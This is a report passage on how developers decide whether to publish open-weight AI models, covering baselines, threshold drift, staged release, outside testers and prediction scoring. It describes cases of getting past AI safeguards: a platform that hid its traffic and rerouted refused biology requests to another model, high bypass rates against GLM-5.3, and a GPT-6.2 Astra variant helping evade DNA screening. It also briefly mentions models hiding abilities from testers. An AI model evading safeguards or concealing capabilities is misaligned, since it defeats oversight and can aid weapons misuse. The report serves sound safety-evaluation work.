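Thinking Machines concedes that it has not settled what evidence would justify wider access to a model, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what changes should pause a release, or how to measure whether society's defences are ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework with stop conditions. Without such conditions, outsiders can't tell what result would have led it to withhold Inkling.

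### When the baseline is wrong

A developer that compares its model with a public one has to measure both correctly. Suppose a new model and its strongest public rival would each score 50 on a hacking test after thorough elicitation. If the developer thoroughly elicits only its own model and measures the rival at 40, the new model appears to add 10 points when it adds none, which can cause a false alarm.

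If the baseline is too high, for example because the rival model has memorised some of the answers, a more capable new model can appear to add nothing, and the developer may wrongly clear it for release.

Early estimates of GLM-5.2's hacking ability differed significantly. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that two security companies had found it level with leading American models. Two government institutes then placed it lower, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The security laboratory Irregular reached a similar view in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

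| Source of the estimate | Closed models that GLM-5.2 resembled |
|---|---|
| Security companies cited by Axios | Leading American models of June 2026 |
| CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026 |
| AISI, on separate hacking skills | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex |
| AISI, on long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025 |
| Irregular | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less reliable |

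Part of the disagreement comes from what each group tested. The security companies measured how well GLM-5.2 investigated incidents and found flaws, while CAISI also measured how well it turned flaws into working attacks. On ExploitBench, which is based on known flaws in the Chrome browser, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent. A developer whose model matched GPT-5.5 might have used the early reports to argue that its release would add nothing, even though its model would have scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2 on this test.

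The government estimates may be somewhat low. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' scores and thinks it slightly underestimated the models. CAISI did not remove GLM-5.2's refusals. This probably made little difference in hacking, since the model never refused the ten exploit-development tasks CAISI used to check its safeguards, but it could matter more in biology. A developer should therefore apply the same elicitation to rivals' models as to its own, and compare them on the specific ability it is concerned about.

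The baseline must also be something the same attackers can use. A hosted model is a poor baseline for open weights if its host reliably blocks dangerous requests, though Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that such safeguards work. Attackers also need hardware that can run the baseline. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), a compressed version of the smaller model needs 180 GB of graphics memory, versus 600 GB for Inkling, yet it scored higher on all four coding tests listed for both. If a small model matches the dangerous abilities of a large public one, publishing it could still bring those abilities to people who couldn't run the large one.

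### How a relative test drifts

Even with perfect measurements, small increases in capability can add up to a large one. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 20 on a dangerous-capability test, and developers agree that a new release may exceed the best existing model by up to 4 points. Five releases can then raise the baseline from 20 to 40. The table compares this rule with two alternatives. One measures every model against the original baseline of 20, and the other sets a fixed limit of 32, the highest score at which a model was cleared in the earlier worked example.

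| Release | Score | At most 4 points above the best existing model | At most 4 points above the frozen baseline | At most 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Second | 28 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Third | 32 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Fourth | 36 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Fifth | 40 | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Measurement error can make the drift faster. If each model answers 100 questions, a measured rise of 4 points is consistent with a true rise of about 15 points.

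In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss for using a "moving target" of this kind. Inkling became part of the baseline within 15 days, when Thinking Machines listed it among the open models it compared with Inkling-Small.

One developer can also raise the baseline sharply with a single release. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent on ExploitBench, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Before Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights, a developer whose model scored 50 percent would have had to justify a rise of about 18 percentage points over Kimi K3, but afterwards it could have argued that the same model added nothing to what was already available.

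A frozen baseline or a fixed limit would prevent this, but only if the wording of the threshold also stays the same. According to the Frontier Model Forum, biological thresholds typically compare a model with other available resources. Each open-weight release can therefore make a threshold harder to cross, unless the threshold specifies a baseline year, as OpenAI's does.

Once a rival has published a stronger model, withholding a weaker one because it exceeds a fixed limit may prevent little harm and still sacrifice the model's benefits. A developer in this position can report that its model is above the limit, then argue separately that publishing it would add little risk. This is more honest than reporting that the model is below the limit, and it lets the next developer see how far the baseline has moved.

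The argument is weaker when a developer only expects someone else to publish an equivalent model soon, because the delay can be valuable. AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Anthropic initially gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after the Mythos Preview announcement, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, but by then those defenders had had a head start on repairs.

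### The unilateralist's curse

So far, this report has considered only one developer's decision, but any of its competitors could publish a dangerous model first. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. They show that even if all the members care only about the common good, the group will act more often than it should, because the member that most underestimates the harm decides for all the others. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner is the bidder who valued the item most and so may have paid too much.

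Suppose ten developers each have a model with a true score of 60, and the threshold is 50. Their estimates are independent and normally distributed around the true score, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each developer has about a 16 percent chance of estimating that its model is below the threshold. But the lowest of the ten estimates will be about 45 on average, and the chance that at least one is below 50 is about 82 percent. If each developer releases its model whenever its estimate is below the threshold, at least one will probably release a dangerous model.

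A margin reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If each of the ten developers has only a 2 percent chance of false clearance, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^10 ≈ 18 percent.

To keep the group's chance at 2 percent, each developer would have to reduce its own to about 0.2 percent. Each could therefore reasonably consider its procedure reliable while the group took a large risk.

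Developers who share tests may also share errors, which changes the calculation. If all ten used the same procedure and always made the same mistakes, the chance of at least one false clearance would be only 2 percent, but whenever one developer cleared a dangerous model, all ten would. If instead a shared blind spot had a 1 percent chance of misleading all ten, and each developer also had an independent 1 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one false clearance would be about 10 percent.

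The expected number of false clearances is about 0.2 in all three cases. For open weights, it may be better to have them clustered on fewer occasions, because the first release already makes the ability available to everyone and later ones may add less harm. But a shared test gives developers less chance to catch one another's mistakes.

Developers with similar models could instead use different tests, share the results, and publish only if every developer clears its own model. Like combining the independent checks described earlier, this would catch more dangerous models but also stop more safe ones. The developers would also have to establish that their models are similar and that their tests don't share a blind spot.

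Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that discourages members of a group from acting alone. The EA Forum lists ways to apply it, including a group decision procedure, discussion before acting, and a norm of deferring to others. Opponents worry that such rules would stop useful actions. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that the original paper concedes that historical experience does not clearly support the principle. Among AI companies, a veto would also let sellers of closed models block open competitors. An impartial reviewer could reduce that problem, but only if every relevant developer accepted its decisions.

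The curse and the argument from marginal risk make each other worse. Once one developer has wrongly published a dangerous model, the other nine can use it as their baseline and publish their own models without showing that those models are safe.

Developers already reach different decisions about similar models. Özcan and colleagues compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which the company hosted under stricter safeguards because it might help with weapons, with an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which had open weights. In July 2025, R1 scored higher on overall capability benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the same abilities as Anthropic's weapons tests, so the comparison doesn't establish that R1 was equally dangerous. But it might have been, and Anthropic's caution could not prevent DeepSeek from publishing it.

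### What open-weight developers disclosed in 2026

Developers can only learn from one another's tests if they publish the results. When Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, it reported no benchmark results for hacking, safeguards or resistance to attacks that hijack an AI agent, according to CAISI. The Next Web reported that Z.ai also published no safety framework for the model. SaferAI's evaluation therefore gave other developers information they needed for their own baselines. It found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models in hacking and biology.

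Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). It planned to use the delay to evaluate the model with vetted security partners. In the model card's section on "Emergent Cyber Capability", Z.ai acknowledges that these abilities developed faster than it expected, especially in the later stages of an attack (KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026)). Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but had not intended such a large improvement in exploiting them.

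Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. In Anthropic's later tests, the model built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's assessment also found GLM-5.3 highly capable at hacking. The two-week delay allowed time for testing, but any safeguards added to the weights during it could still be removed.

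When American and British government institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, it did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 still scored 32.2 percent in Z.ai's tests because the benchmark gives partial credit. A developer that uses Kimi K3 as a baseline should compare complete successes as well as total scores, because two models could be a few points apart even though only one can finish an attack.

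Mistral released Shieldstral, an open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Companies that host open models can use it to help filter dangerous requests, but it provides no evidence about what Mistral's other models can do. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues had criticised Mistral for publishing a framework for moderating inputs without further capability testing.

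Amazon released the weights of Ergo, its 1.1-trillion-parameter coding model, on 1 December. It reported that Ergo came first among American open-weight models on seven coding benchmarks (Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*). Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on three benchmarks, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Amazon could cite these results to argue that Ergo adds little to what programmers can already download, but they do not measure its ability to help with weapons or attacks. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* requires safeguards when a model crosses a "Critical Capability Threshold", and a rival's higher coding score is not evidence that Ergo is below one.

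## Release in stages, use outside testers and check earlier judgements

A developer that is unsure about a model can host it for a growing group of users, learn from each stage, and publish the weights last, since that step is irreversible. Thinking Machines proposes starting with limited hosted access, then opening monitored access to the public, and eventually publishing the weights. It also suggests offering hosted fine-tuning before publication, which lets customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's computers.

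Thinking Machines does not assume that every model will reach the last stage, but it has not yet decided what should stop a model from advancing. The stop conditions in this table are therefore only suggestions.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Finding that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited hosted access | What skilled, cooperative users can do with the model | What attackers or the general public would do | Users complete a dangerous step that the developer's tests suggested was beyond the model |
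| General hosted access | What people attempt, and how they get around safeguards | What people hide, or could do without safeguards | Someone gets more dangerous help than the tests predicted |
| Hosted fine-tuning | How much other people's training improves the model | The effect of methods the service does not offer | A customer's version scores above the limit for clearance |
| Published weights | What anyone can make of the model | Most private use | None, because the developer cannot undo the release |

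### What limited access revealed about Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so they could repair their systems. The flaws were good evidence of capability, because the model could not have memorised flaws that nobody knew about. Such results would be a reason for a developer to halt a planned release of model weights.

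Defenders' failures would have been much weaker evidence. They were trying to find and repair flaws rather than break into a guarded network unnoticed, so they could have missed abilities an attacker would use. Limited releases can also leak. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) cited a leak involving Mythos that month as a sign that Anthropic's security was not good enough for such a model.

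A limited release can also expose weak safeguards while few people have access. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to selected organisations on 26 June 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66 percent of high-risk biology requests in tests during that stage, while the best models refused more than 90 percent.

### What general access revealed about biological misuse

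General access brings in people whom a developer would never choose as testers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic did not claim that any of the researchers intended harm.

The first case began in May, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to find mutations that would help a mosquito-borne virus spread and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that kept no record of conversations. Its developers also built a way to send requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts,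 but the operator regained access within days.

In another case, a researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher could use only the weakest ones, and the company judged that these gave mainly clerical help. In a third case, a reseller's customer had the much stronger Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the project explicitly aimed to weaken a virus.

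Laboratory tests could not have shown who wanted this help or how far they would go to get it. The cases also show a possible gap in developers' threat models. Many biological thresholds concern novices, but these users were working scientists, and some appeared to have laboratories and virus samples. A developer that sees similar use of its own model should test how much the model helps experts before publishing the weights.

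Anthropic could find these cases partly because it hosts its models, as CBS News pointed out. But it could not follow users to other companies' models, and it had to infer from conversations how much Claude had helped in the laboratory.

Only one of the misuse cases in the September report involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is weak evidence that those models are safe to publish. They have stricter safeguards, and the public cannot use Mythos, so there may be so few cases because of restrictions that publishing the models would remove.

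A small trial can also miss rare misuse. Suppose one user in 100,000 would try to misuse a model. A trial with 1,000 users would have only about a 1 percent chance of including such a person, whereas a general release to 1 million users would include about ten.

### Hosted fine-tuning

Hosted fine-tuning is the closest option to publishing a model that still lets the developer withdraw access. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, acknowledges that it allows more serious misuse than ordinary hosted access. Hosted fine-tuning also brings in expertise that the developer may lack. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

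With customers' permission, a developer can run its dangerous-capability tests on the versions of its model that they make. If the highest-scoring version beats the developer's own worst-case version by 8 points, the developer's attack on its model was too weak. A low score is less informative, because attackers are unlikely to upload incriminating data to a server that the provider can inspect, and they may use methods that the service does not support.

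### The cost of going slowly

Staging a release takes time, and a competitor may publish its model first. In December 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its v3.2 model with documentation that mentioned no safety tests, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. The article said v3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but warned that such releases strengthen the case for others to cut corners.

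This is a good reason to move quickly through the stages, but a weaker reason to skip them. Customers can use the model while it is hosted, so the delay holds back only the extra benefits of open weights. The developer can also run laboratory trials and worst-case fine-tuning during the hosted stages instead of before them. If a competitor publishes a comparable model, the developer can use what it has learned so far to reassess how much risk its own release would add.

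Each stage should have a date by which the developer must decide whether to go on, stay or go back. Without this deadline, a temporary stage can become permanent by default. But if the model advances automatically on that date, the stage delays the release without making it safer. Thinking Machines notes that the stages have to move fast enough for what defenders learn to still be useful.

### What outside testers need

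A developer's own testers share its tools, its assumptions and often its interest in a launch. Outside testers can notice what internal testers miss, but only with enough access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What else they learn | Time |
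|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it with safeguards on or off, and read its reasoning | Outlines of the training data, safeguards and internal test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it and see the probabilities behind its choice of words | Also how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal activity | Also detailed training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days |

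Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as large jumps where the release depends on the test results. They consider fine-tuning access especially valuable for open-weight models, so AL1 gives testers too little access to inform a decision to publish weights. Developers usually resist deeper access because testers might leak the model's design or weights. That objection is much weaker when the developer plans to publish the weights anyway, although a leak would still matter if the tests led the developer to withhold the model.

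Testers often get too little time. The EU Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio also had one week with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April 2026. Charnock and colleagues found that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only obvious problems.

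Outside testers also need to test the version that the developer will release. The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim. A longer test can make this problem worse, because a model may change substantially over 20 days of testing. A developer can address this by giving testers an early version for the longer tests and the final version for a shorter repeat.

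### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

A test last autumn followed roughly this pattern. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access |
| 30 October | It reports preliminary findings to OpenAI |
| 6 November | It receives updated versions |
| 13 November | It delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

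SecureBio tested variants with full safeguards, with the separate biology filters off, and with no biological safeguards. In one test, it asked the model to get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With their filters off, earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, but the first GPT-6.2 Astra variant refused only 2.1 percent. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, although its advice might still have worked for the dangerous one.

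After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request even with the filters off. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have noticed the fault. But the fault would have mattered if someone had got past the filters or OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer. A developer that assumed the new model would refuse as reliably as its predecessor would have missed the fault.

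For an open-weight release, the variant without safeguards would have mattered most. It scored 69.8 percent on the DNA-screening task, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8 percent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the initial variant with its filters off scored about 61 percent, about 3 points above GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio found mixed changes in biological ability and no clear jump. This supports the view that the new model was about as capable as the old one, but does not show that either would be safe to publish.

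SecureBio had 15 weekdays in total, five fewer than the Code recommends, and only a week with the updated versions. OpenAI released the model two weekdays after the final report, which would have left little time to respond to a serious new problem.

### Freedom to publish and embedded assessors

If a developer can suppress unfavourable results, outsiders cannot tell whether a report without any is complete. SecureBio's published principles let developers identify confidential business information but do not let them remove findings because they are unfavourable. SecureBio also keeps some test tasks entirely private and reports only summary scores, so that developers cannot train their models to pass.

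Developers do not always accept such terms. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of outside evaluators at Anthropic. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received company computers, office space and broadly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require METR to remove certain information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

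On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including training data, source code and unfinished versions of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as linking the scheme to its commitment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises that includes independent assessment of safety controls.

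In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the scheme fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that it expected to deepen them (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

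These first assessments mainly test whether models act against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would detect this behaviour. They could help show whether a model is hiding abilities from its testers, but they do not directly measure whether the model could help someone make a weapon. A developer that wants to publish weights still needs specialists to test for that.

Even a well-informed assessor may be unable to share the evidence. A separate METR study published in November found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had removed a lot of material, and co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder for others to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). For an open-weight release, a developer could let a second outside team see the unredacted evidence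 before the decision.

### Write the prediction down

A developer can learn from a release decision only if it knows what it believed at the time. Before the release, it should record the probability that the model is above the threshold, the reasons for that figure, and what later result would show that the judgement was wrong. Without this record, it will be tempted to remember being less confident than it was.

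The record must also identify exactly what the developer tested. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, defines a test result as the performance of a specified system under a specified procedure (2026). The system includes the model's instructions, settings, tools and safeguards.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that the person responsible for a decision also write down what they do not understand and whether it matters. That person would have to show that they can explain the safety argument, make predictions from it and revise it when challenged. This could expose a manager who has approved a long, polished safety document without understanding it. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company, but do not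 yet know whether their tests of understanding work in practice.

Later corrections should not erase the original judgement. METR (2026) kept both the original and updated versions of its review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report and explained the differences in an appendix.

### Retest old models and score the predictions

Some months later, the developer can retest the model with newer tools and training methods. It should first repeat the original procedure and check that the score is the same. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether a higher score came from better elicitation or from a change in the test. Published weights make retesting easier because anyone can keep an unchanged copy, while a host may withdraw an old model.

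The developer should retest models it held back as well as those it released. If it retests only released models, it can find models it wrongly cleared but not those it wrongly held back.

It can then score its predictions. One common method, the logarithmic score, gives each prediction a penalty of

−ln(q),

where q is the probability that the developer gave to what turned out to be true. Suppose one developer gives each of five models a 1 percent chance of being above the threshold, another gives each a 10 percent chance, and retests show that one model was above it. The first developer's total penalty is about 4.6 and the second's is about 2.7. If none of the five was above the threshold, the penalties would be about 0.05 and 0.53, so confidence pays only when it is justified.

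Another common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the prediction and the outcome. It is less suitable here because it hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If a model turns out to be above the threshold, a prediction of 1 percent gets a Brier penalty of 0.980 and a prediction of 0.1 percent gets 0.998, while the logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. The distinction matters because a developer might go ahead with an irreversible release at 0.1 percent but not at 1 percent.

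A model that passes twice may still be above the threshold, because the retest can also miss an ability. The developer can make more reliable predictions about measurable results, such as a 90 percent chance that no outside team will raise the model's score above 40 within a year. Making several such predictions for each model would give the developer a useful track record much sooner.

The developer should use these results to adjust the next gate. In the earlier worked example, the developer allowed 10 points for better elicitation, and a model cleared if it scored 32 percent or less. Suppose retests of five old models raise their scores by 4, 7, 9, 13 and 16 points. Two of the five increases exceed the 10-point allowance. If the developer raises the allowance to 16 points, a model must score 26 percent or less to clear.

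### When later testing raised the estimate

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of further testing changing an earlier judgement. OpenAI at first had doubts about whether the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but concluded after more testing that it had. In the UK AI Security Institute's contest, the testers missed a hacking ability that training revealed after the contest ended.

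In an older case, people found only after release that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, could produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but Transformer reports that it still circulates widely.

None of these cases involved a developer retesting an open-weight model that it had formally cleared and finding it above a capability threshold. They show that early estimates can be too low, but not how often. They are also a biased sample, since a retest that confirms the original result attracts much less attention.

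### Why the record grows slowly

If a developer publishes four models a year and correctly gives each a 5 percent chance of being above the threshold, it should expect only one of them to be above it in five years. By then, its models and tests will have changed. Release records alone therefore cannot establish the low error rates that an irreversible decision may require.

Waiting for harm is an even slower way to learn whether a model is above the threshold. Suppose a published model has a 10 percent chance of being above it, and a model above it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. After a year without a catastrophe, the chance that the model is above the threshold falls only from 10 percent to 9.99 percent. Smaller incidents would be more informative if people reliably detected them and traced them to the model, but the developer has no record of how people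 use private copies.

Developers could build a record faster by combining their results. Outside testers who work with several companies could combine them, because they can apply the same procedure to many models and keep the original predictions. They could publish how often retests raised a score beyond the developer's stated allowance, without revealing the dangerous test questions. Developers would have to agree to this before seeing the results; otherwise, those whose models did badly would have a reason to withdraw.
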